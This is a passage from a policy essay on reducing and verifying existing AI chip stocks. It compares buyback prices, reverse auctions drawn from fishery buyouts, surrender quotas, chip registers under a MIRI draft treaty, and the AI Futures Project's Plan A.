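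The price for broken boards can be too high or too low. The fictional owner values its failed H100s at $200 each, so an offer of $300 each would bring in all 100 for $30,000, a tiny part of the budget. At $5,000, dealers would import dead boards. If the program paid nothing, owners would keep their broken boards or sell them for parts, and somebody might combine several into a working board. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. Those rules would apply whether or not the owner had accepted the payment.

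A high price for working boards can also encourage repairs. A dead V100 isn't worth a $500 repair if a working one sells for $60, but it would be if the government paid $2,300 for each working V100. The program would then be buying capacity that it had helped to create. Separate prices close to each model's value avoid this problem, because owners would already make the repairs that these prices reward. For example, an owner would repair an H100 without the program if the job cost much less than $20,000.

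### Offers for a whole fleet

The government could make a single all-or-nothing offer of $12.9 million for the owner's entire fleet instead of pricing each board. The owner would accept because it values the fleet at $12.28 million. This costs the same as separate prices but requires officials to estimate only the fleet's total value. If they value the B200s $500,000 too high and the H100s $500,000 too low, the errors cancel out, whereas with separate prices the owner would keep the H100s.

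An offer for the whole fleet also helps when chips of the same model differ in value. If the values of the 250 H100s vary independently between $10,000 and $30,000, their total will almost always fall within $300,000 of $5 million, so an offer of $5.3 million for all of them would nearly always succeed. This would save $2.2 million compared with paying $30,000 each. The saving disappears if the values rise and fall together, for example because one customer rents the entire cluster, since officials are then as uncertain about the total as about each chip.

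The drawback of a fleet offer is that the owner surrenders nothing if it is even slightly too low. An offer of $12 million would bring in no chips, while separate prices for each model would still bring in the other models if one price were too low. The owner could also move its best B200s to a subsidiary and present the rest as its whole fleet, so officials need a reliable record of what it held beforehand.

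### Owners who wait for a better offer

Owners may hold back chips if they expect the government to raise its offer. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* says Taiwan may have set its early prices too low when it bought out offshore fishing boats, which led to later rounds at higher prices. The chapter suggests announcing in advance that the payment will fall the longer an owner waits.

The payment has to fall faster than the chip earns money. Suppose an H100 brings in $1,000 a month after costs, and the program starts by paying $21,000. If the payment falls by $420 a month, the owner gains $580 by waiting a month. If it falls by $1,050, the owner loses $50. An idle H100 earns nothing, so its owner would have a reason to sell early even if the payment fell only slightly. A slowly falling payment therefore brings in idle chips first, and their owners may have needed the least persuasion.

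If the payment falls steeply, it may also drop below what a chip is worth to its owner, and anyone who missed the early dates will then keep their chips. Officials who still want those chips will be tempted to raise the price again, and owners who expect this will ignore the schedule. The government could make its promise not to raise the price more believable by guaranteeing to pay earlier sellers the difference if it does. If it had already bought 10,000 chips, a $2,000 increase would then cost an extra $20 million in payments to those sellers.

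Sticking to one schedule also prevents officials from learning as they go. British Columbia retired salmon boats in several rounds between 1998 and 2000, and people involved believed the flexibility let them retire more boats at a lower cost. For chips, a small trial with a published end date might let officials learn some of the same things without encouraging everyone else to wait.

The prospect of payment can change what owners do before a program starts. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* cites anecdotal evidence that Norwegian boat owners dropped a plan to finance their own buyback when the government offered public money. *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) discusses theoretical work showing that boat owners who expect future buyouts have more reason to expand now. Chip owners might likewise postpone retiring old boards or buy extra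 ones. Excluding boards bought after the announcement wouldn't stop people who bought earlier because they guessed that a program was coming.

### The New England groundfish auction

In a reverse auction, sellers state the price they would accept and the buyer takes the best offers until the money runs out. The US government used this method to reduce the Northeast's fleet of groundfish boats, which catch cod, haddock and other fish that live near the seabed. The fleet had grown rapidly in the 1970s, and several fish stocks had fallen to record lows. Kitts and Thunberg (1998) report in *Description and Impacts of Northeast Groundfish Fishery Buyout Programs* that two buyouts between 1995 and 1998 spent $24.4 million on 79 boats. The government wanted both to protect the fish and to help struggling fishermen leave the industry.

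Officials divided each bid by the boat's average yearly groundfish revenue in its best three years from 1991 to 1994, and accepted the bids with the lowest scores first. A bid of $300,000 for a boat that earned $400,000 a year scored 0.75. A bid of $150,000 for a boat that earned $100,000 a year scored 1.5 and ranked lower, even though it was half as large. Boats had to be able to fish under their own power and to have earned at least 65% of their revenue from groundfish in three of the four years.

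The winning bids averaged about $309,000 and ranged from $50,000 to $1 million. The average score was 0.92, so owners typically sold for a little less than a year's groundfish revenue. The boats were about 22 years old on average, but they had used 73% of the fishing days regulators allowed them in 1996, compared with 21% for the whole fleet. According to GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), the boats held less than 5% of the commercial groundfish permits but had caught about 19% of the fish.

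So most of the boats this voluntary program bought were not useless. The ranking favored owners of active boats, and the 65% rule kept out owners who rarely fished for groundfish, though the results don't show how much each contributed. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* argues that ranking bids by a boat's size or engine power would have favored less efficient owners, because a boat of a given size is worth less to them. Some sellers would probably have left soon anyway. In GAO's survey of 54 participants, 24% said the buyout let them sell an old boat or get a price they couldn't get on the open market.

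The program's weakness was that many remaining owners held permits they seldom or never used, and nothing stopped them from starting to fish. GAO found that 62 previously inactive boats had begun catching groundfish. By 1998 their catch was only about 10% of what the buyout had removed, but their capacity, measured by length, tonnage and engine power, was over two-thirds that of the 79 boats the program bought. Some sellers also returned to fishing. They used the buyout money to buy eight boats, which caught 1.5 million pounds in 1998, up from 0.8 million under their previous owners in 1996. This offset about another 5% of the reduction.

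Kitts and Thunberg calculate that the buyout removed 16.8% of the fishing days the fleet used in 1996 but only 4.9% of the days it was allowed to use. The 16.8% figure measures the immediate effect on the fish, while the 4.9% figure is a better guide to how much fishing owners could resume later.

Idle AI chips are like unused permits, so a chip auction should divide each bid by the chips' tested capacity and ignore how much the owner has used them.

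Other fishery programs did more to keep capacity from returning. In the Bering Sea, Congress paid for the removal of nine of 30 factory trawlers and barred new ones except as replacements. The remaining owners formed a cooperative that divided up the catch, so they no longer had to race for fish, and they voluntarily idled four more trawlers. On the Pacific coast, a $46 million auction in 2003 drew 108 bidders, retired 91 boats and banned them from all commercial fishing. Strabo and colleagues estimate that the boats that stayed gained about $24 million over seven years after variable costs and program fees. Chip owners who didn't sell might also gain, since a large purchase would make the remaining chips scarcer, and a government could charge them part of the cost.

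### Running the auction with chips

Suppose the government has $8.4 million, and the fictional owner bids separately for each model and asks exactly what its boards are worth. The government buys the boards with the lowest asking price per working H100-equivalent first, so it takes the V100s, then the A100s and the B200s, for $7.26 million in total. The remaining $1.14 million buys 57 H100s. The auction removes 524 H100-equivalents, or 73% of the fleet, compared with 65% for the same money at a fixed $18,000.

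But an owner who receives whatever it asks for has a reason to ask for more. If it guesses that the government will accept up to $20,000 per H100-equivalent, it will ask for nearly that much for every model. The same budget then buys about 420 H100-equivalents, or 59%, which is worse than the fixed price. Kitts and Thunberg say the New England process encouraged owners to bid the lowest amount they would accept. That is plausible when many boat owners compete for limited money and none knows the cutoff. It is much less likely for chips, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power and could easily guess one another's bids.

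When Texas bought back shrimp licenses, officials calculated a maximum price for each license and bought first from the owners whose bids were furthest below it. A chip program could likewise use its price list as a ceiling for bids. Officials would still have to estimate each chip model's value, but an estimate that was somewhat too high would cost them less than if they paid the list price to every seller.

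An auction may also miss owners who would sell their chips for little. *To bid or not to bid*, a dissertation on two fishing-license buybacks, found that some people who were not very active in the fishery and would have accepted relatively little had trouble deciding whether to take part and never bid. A university lab with a dozen old A100s might do the same. Small owners would probably find a fixed price easier, while officials could negotiate with large ones.

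Officials would also have to decide whether bids are binding. In New England, winning bidders could reconsider before the sale. Chip prices can change a lot in a few weeks, so owners with that option would withdraw if prices rose and sell if they fell. Binding bids would prevent this, but owners would ask for more money to cover the risk that prices rise.

### Owners whom a price won't reach

All of these rules assume that the owner would sell for close to the chips' commercial value. If someone with a fleet like the fictional one wanted it for a prohibited project they valued at $100 million, the government would have to pay about $139,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly seven times the price at which the ordinary owner would sell the whole fleet. If the government offered that rate publicly, other owners would claim it too, and buying the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would cost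 about $2.8 trillion. Offering it only to people suspected of planning a prohibited project would give owners an incentive to appear dangerous.

If officials know where the chips are, they don't need the owner's agreement. Scher and colleagues note that the US government might be able to take chips for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it paid appropriate compensation. The price would then affect how fairly the government treated the owner, but the owner could no longer choose which chips to keep.

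Refusals of a generous voluntary offer may still be informative, but only if officials already know that the owner has chips. An owner who turns down 50% more than the market price has some reason to keep the chips, and officials could ask what it is. Many answers would be innocent, such as a customer contract or a research project already under way. The owner of a secret cluster would not reply, and officials would not notice the refusal.

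## Quotas and baseline declarations for AI chips

An owner can refuse any price offered for its chips, but a quota obliges it to surrender a set amount of them. Suppose a government orders an owner of 1,000 boards to give up 50%. Officials have to specify the total that the 50% applies to, and they have to know how many boards the owner started with.

### What a 50% quota removes

| How officials count the 50% | What the owner hands in | Capacity removed (H100-equivalents) | Owner's loss |
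|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | 100 failed H100s, 200 V100s, 200 A100s | 90 (12.6%) | $0.9 million |
| Working capacity | all V100s and A100s, 103 B200s | 359 (50%) | $5.4 million |
| Working boards of each model | 100 V100s, 150 A100s, 125 H100s, 75 B200s | 359 (50%) | $6.1 million |

If the quota counts boards, the owner hands in the 500 cheapest boards and loses only 7% of the fleet's value. The remaining chips could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in about 19 days, compared with 16 for the whole fleet.

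A quota on working capacity removes half of the capacity whatever the chips are worth. This is its main advantage over a price list, which can fail to bring in any chips of a given model if officials misjudge that model's value. The owner still chooses which chips to give up and starts with those worth least to it per H100-equivalent, so it keeps all 250 working H100s. If the owner valued a B200 at more than $46,000, it would hand in 237 H100s instead and keep every B200.

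Under the capacity quota, as with prices based on speed, an owner would keep chips whose value lies mainly in their memory, such as H20s. A separate quota for each model halves speed, memory and bandwidth together, so nobody has to agree on a formula that combines them. It costs the fictional owner about $750,000 more than the capacity quota because the owner can no longer choose which models to surrender.

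The owner could still choose within each model and hand in its least reliable H100s. If officials have a list of serial numbers, they can prevent this by drawing from it at random. Even a draw of 500 boards from the whole fleet, ignoring model and condition, would remove between 47% and 53% of the capacity about 19 times out of 20. However, a random draw would break up servers, so the remaining chips might be worth less than half the fleet's original value. Officials could limit that loss by drawing whole servers.

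### Errors in the declaration

A percentage quota applies only to what the owner declares. If the owner leaves out its 150 B200s, it declares 372 H100-equivalents instead of 717, and a 50% capacity quota requires it to surrender 186. It can meet that quota by surrendering its V100s, its A100s and 64 H100s. Official records would show full compliance, but the program would have removed only 26% of the owner's true capacity.

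In general,

share removed = quota × (1 − share hidden)

With the B200s hidden, the 50% quota applies to only 52% of the fleet's capacity, so the program removes 26% of the total. Each H100-equivalent that the owner hides reduces the amount it must surrender by half an H100-equivalent. Under a 90% quota, the reduction would be nine-tenths, so a stricter quota gives owners more reason to hide chips. Syria's government likewise had a reason to hide weapons because it was required to destroy all of them.

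The owner could get the same result by moving the B200s abroad before the baseline date, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals before its weapons were counted. A government should therefore choose a baseline date earlier than the quota's announcement and use sales records to reconstruct the holdings on that date.

Overstating the condition of chips also weakens a quota. If officials credit the 100 failed H100s at their nameplate rating, the declared total rises to 817 H100-equivalents and the quota to 408.5. The owner meets 100 of that with the failed chips, so the program removes 43% of the working capacity instead of 50%. If the owner also hides the B200s, the program removes only 19%.

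### The register in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed rules for declaring AI chips. It doesn't set a surrender quota, but a quota would need much the same register of chips.

Each state would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to submit its register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for the agreement's technical body to approve the move.

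The register doesn't require an entry for the chips' condition, so a government that based a capacity quota on the register would have to test the chips or assume they all worked.

The draft also forbids splitting clusters to escape the threshold. Without that rule, the fictional owner could divide its 717 H100-equivalents among 45 buildings, with slightly less than 16 in each. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. It also forbids owners from rotating smaller groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

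By the draft's arithmetic, 100 H100-equivalents could reach the training ceiling in 117 days, so an owner with any larger cluster of undeclared chips could finish a prohibited run before the register was due at 120 days. Scher and colleagues consider earlier deadlines for the largest data centers, but warn that a staged process might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### Credit for broken chips

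Under Article V, a broken chip counts as functional until officials certify its destruction. Without this rule, an owner could report 50 H100s as broken, drop them from the register and secretly repair them. The owner must instead keep accounting for all 50, so it gains nothing from a false report.

Under a percentage quota, the same rule would reward owners for holding dead boards. Each dead H100 raises the declared total by one H100-equivalent and the quota by half of one, but counts as a full H100-equivalent when surrendered. The fictional owner could meet its entire quota with 717 dead H100s, without giving up a working chip. It already has 100 and could buy the other 617 for about $123,000, at $200 each.

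A government could keep the rule and avoid this problem by testing the fleet, setting a ceiling at half of its working capacity, or 358.5 H100-equivalents, and counting every board the owner kept, working or not, against that ceiling. The owner would have to get rid of all 100 dead boards as well as half of its working capacity. Reporting a working H100 as broken would only hurt the owner, because it would lower the ceiling by half an H100-equivalent while the chip still counted in full. The owner would instead want faulty boards to pass the first test, so that test should last several days.

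Scher and colleagues avoid the problem in their own draft because its limit of 16 H100-equivalents also caps how much hardware an owner may keep unmonitored. A broken chip counts toward that cap, so the owner has a reason to have it destroyed.

### Checking a declaration

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a "census" of existing AI chips. The report is mainly about a proposed secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and prove what the chip was doing, or prevent forbidden uses. The census would use chipmakers' records and any government registries to find chips already in use, which don't have this processor. Engineers might later add it to some of them.

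Aarne and Petrie think a census could fairly easily reach very high coverage, because a few large companies hold most of the chips and export controls already require them to keep records. The census would include even fairly small holdings, because a registry costs little to run and would make it much easier to extend oversight later if small clusters turned out to be dangerous.

Public information is a poor substitute for the companies' own records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they made up 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

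Inspectors can compare the records with what they find on site. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to confirm that the registered owner still has each chip. In a passage about testing new devices for tampering, they give the arithmetic of random sampling. If inspectors check a proportion *p* of all chips and *n* chips have something wrong with them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

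With 1,000 bad chips and a sample of one in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one bad chip is 63%. The same calculation works for registered chips that an owner has secretly sold.

Sampling from the register can't detect chips that were never on it. Inspectors should therefore draw their sample from the seller's records. Suppose the fictional owner bought all 1,000 boards new from Nvidia and declared everything except the B200s. If inspectors picked 20 serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records and asked to see those boards, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one was an undeclared B200.

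Electricity use provides another check. At full rated power, the working boards the owner declared would draw about 355 kilowatts. The 150 B200s would add 150 kilowatts, an increase of more than 40%, which should be obvious from the electricity bill if all the chips are in one building. But the owner could put the B200s in a factory that already uses a lot of power, or leave them switched off until the inspectors stopped checking.

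*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching mainly for secret data centers. Only a few factories make the chips, while a data center can be hard to recognize from outside. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so even a site with about 5,000 chips may matter. Once inspectors have counted the chips at a declared site, cameras can show whether any leave.

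### Where the checks fail

Sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence of nearly 300,000, so on the median estimate there is no public evidence of more than half of the smuggled capacity.

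A front company can make chip smuggling look like an ordinary sale. Fortune (2026) describes an American case in which a marketing executive allegedly looked for partners who could find buyers in China or set up a front company there. According to court records, his business partner replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and told him to delete those lines. In a scheme like this, the manufacturer could have accurate records of the first buyer and still be unable to use them to find the chips.

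The research organization C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would have bought only around 430 H100s at 2025 prices. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

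The buyer's identity may also be unclear. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that may be Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, imported $4.6 billion worth of it between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed's ownership is complicated and may include people with ties to China. An inspector could confirm that such a company had received its chips and still not know who controlled the chips.

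Small clusters are a different problem because nobody has to smuggle them. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. Owners with fewer than 16 wouldn't appear on the register, so somebody could buy chips from 50 of them and assemble a cluster of several hundred. The draft asks states to make "reasonable efforts" to notice such purchases but doesn't require them to register every sale.

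Smaller clusters may also come to matter. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and less than two after two years to give the same protection. The draft would restrict research into new algorithms partly for this reason.

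### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until about 2040. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, which the group published before the scenario, lists an international chip registry among the measures such an agreement would need.

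Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how it treats existing chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would locate the large data centers by their size and power use, and trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side could audit. Owners would have to put all of their chips under monitoring rather than surrender half of them.

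The forecasters estimate that this process would locate 98.5% of existing chips. If owners hid the remaining 1.5%, a 50% quota would still remove 49.25% of the true capacity. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 300,000, which could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under an hour.

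The AI Futures Project is less worried because it compares the hidden chips with the much larger number under monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using 1.5% of a country's chips would take more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The plan is meant to be complete before then.

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China today. If a third of the country's computing power comes from smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, investigators who found every legal chip could miss only about one in 22 of the smuggled ones to reach that figure. But they would have the Chinese government's help, and many smuggled chips may be in large data centers it already knows about. The scenario is also set in the late 2020s, when the chips smuggled by 2025 will probably make up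 a smaller share of the total. The government's help would be of little use, though, if it wanted to hide chips.

### Objections to Plan A

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to some critics who said that tracking every AI chip would create a surveillance state. He compares the rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax and Adderall, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to do the same, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States.

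He concedes that the plan has other drawbacks. It would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and might require a tax on consumer hardware if production grew quickly. But he points out that the United States had already introduced some similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, and few people objected.

The comparison with drugs works well for new chips because there are only a few factories to supervise. It works less well for existing chips because a census would have to find nearly every large cluster, whereas drug regulators don't have to account for every pill that patients already have at home. The January rules should improve records of later sales, but they can't fill gaps in records of earlier ones.

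One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more serious objection, arguing that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which even a perfect count of data-center chips wouldn't prevent. Others replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of this progress depends on having a lot of computing power anyway. The first reader wanted legal limits on sharing research, but Kokotajlo thought these would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

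Another reader pointed out that governments could probably run larger secret projects than anyone else. If the American and Chinese governments alone had an efficient algorithm, each might use it without the other knowing. A chip register would then offer little protection, because the government compiling it would also be hiding the chips.

### Whether a quota is still voluntary

A quota on its own makes surrender compulsory, though the owner may still choose which chips to give up. Scher and colleagues argue that compulsion is necessary because some owners will refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and even willing countries won't trust each other. They expect that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips.

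A quota can be voluntary if owners agree to it by contract. A government could offer the fictional owner $6.4 million for half of the working boards of each model, about 5% more than those boards are worth to the owner. If the owner accepted, it couldn't keep all the boards of its best models. This addresses selection within a fleet, but not owners who never sign. The price might also need to be higher, because half of a training cluster can be worth much less than half as much as the whole cluster.

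Under compulsory declaration with optional sale, every owner above a certain size would have to register its chips but could decide whether to sell them. At a flat price of $5,000, the fictional owner would still keep its 250 working H100s and 150 B200s, but officials would know that it had them and where they were. The government could also exclude dealers by refusing to pay for boards that weren't on the register at the baseline date.

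Owners might still lie if they thought the register was a first step toward confiscation. The government could make honesty safer by promising full compensation for any declared chip it later took, and none for an undeclared one. This wouldn't persuade someone who wanted the chips for a prohibited project.

Governments could start collecting declarations before agreeing on any surrender. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the United States and China to prepare verification measures. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) proposed verified disclosures of how companies divide their computing power, calling them "a promising first step". These disclosures would cover how companies use their chips, so they would need to be combined with an inventory to serve as a baseline.

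Compulsory surrender could apply only to large holders. The five largest owners hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so requiring them to surrender half their capacity would remove about 35% of the total. Compensating them for 7.1 million H100-equivalents at $20,000 each would cost about $142 billion. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, new chips would replace the lost capacity in less than six months, so the quota would also need limits on new purchases.

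Officials could inspect five companies much more easily than thousands of small owners, who could keep selling voluntarily. But a large company could sell its best chips to a smaller one before the baseline date, or rent them back from a new firm it didn't formally own. The MIRI draft's rule that officials must approve transfers would help after the agreement began. For earlier transfers, officials would have to compare the register with past sales and apply the quota to whoever owned the chips on the baseline date.
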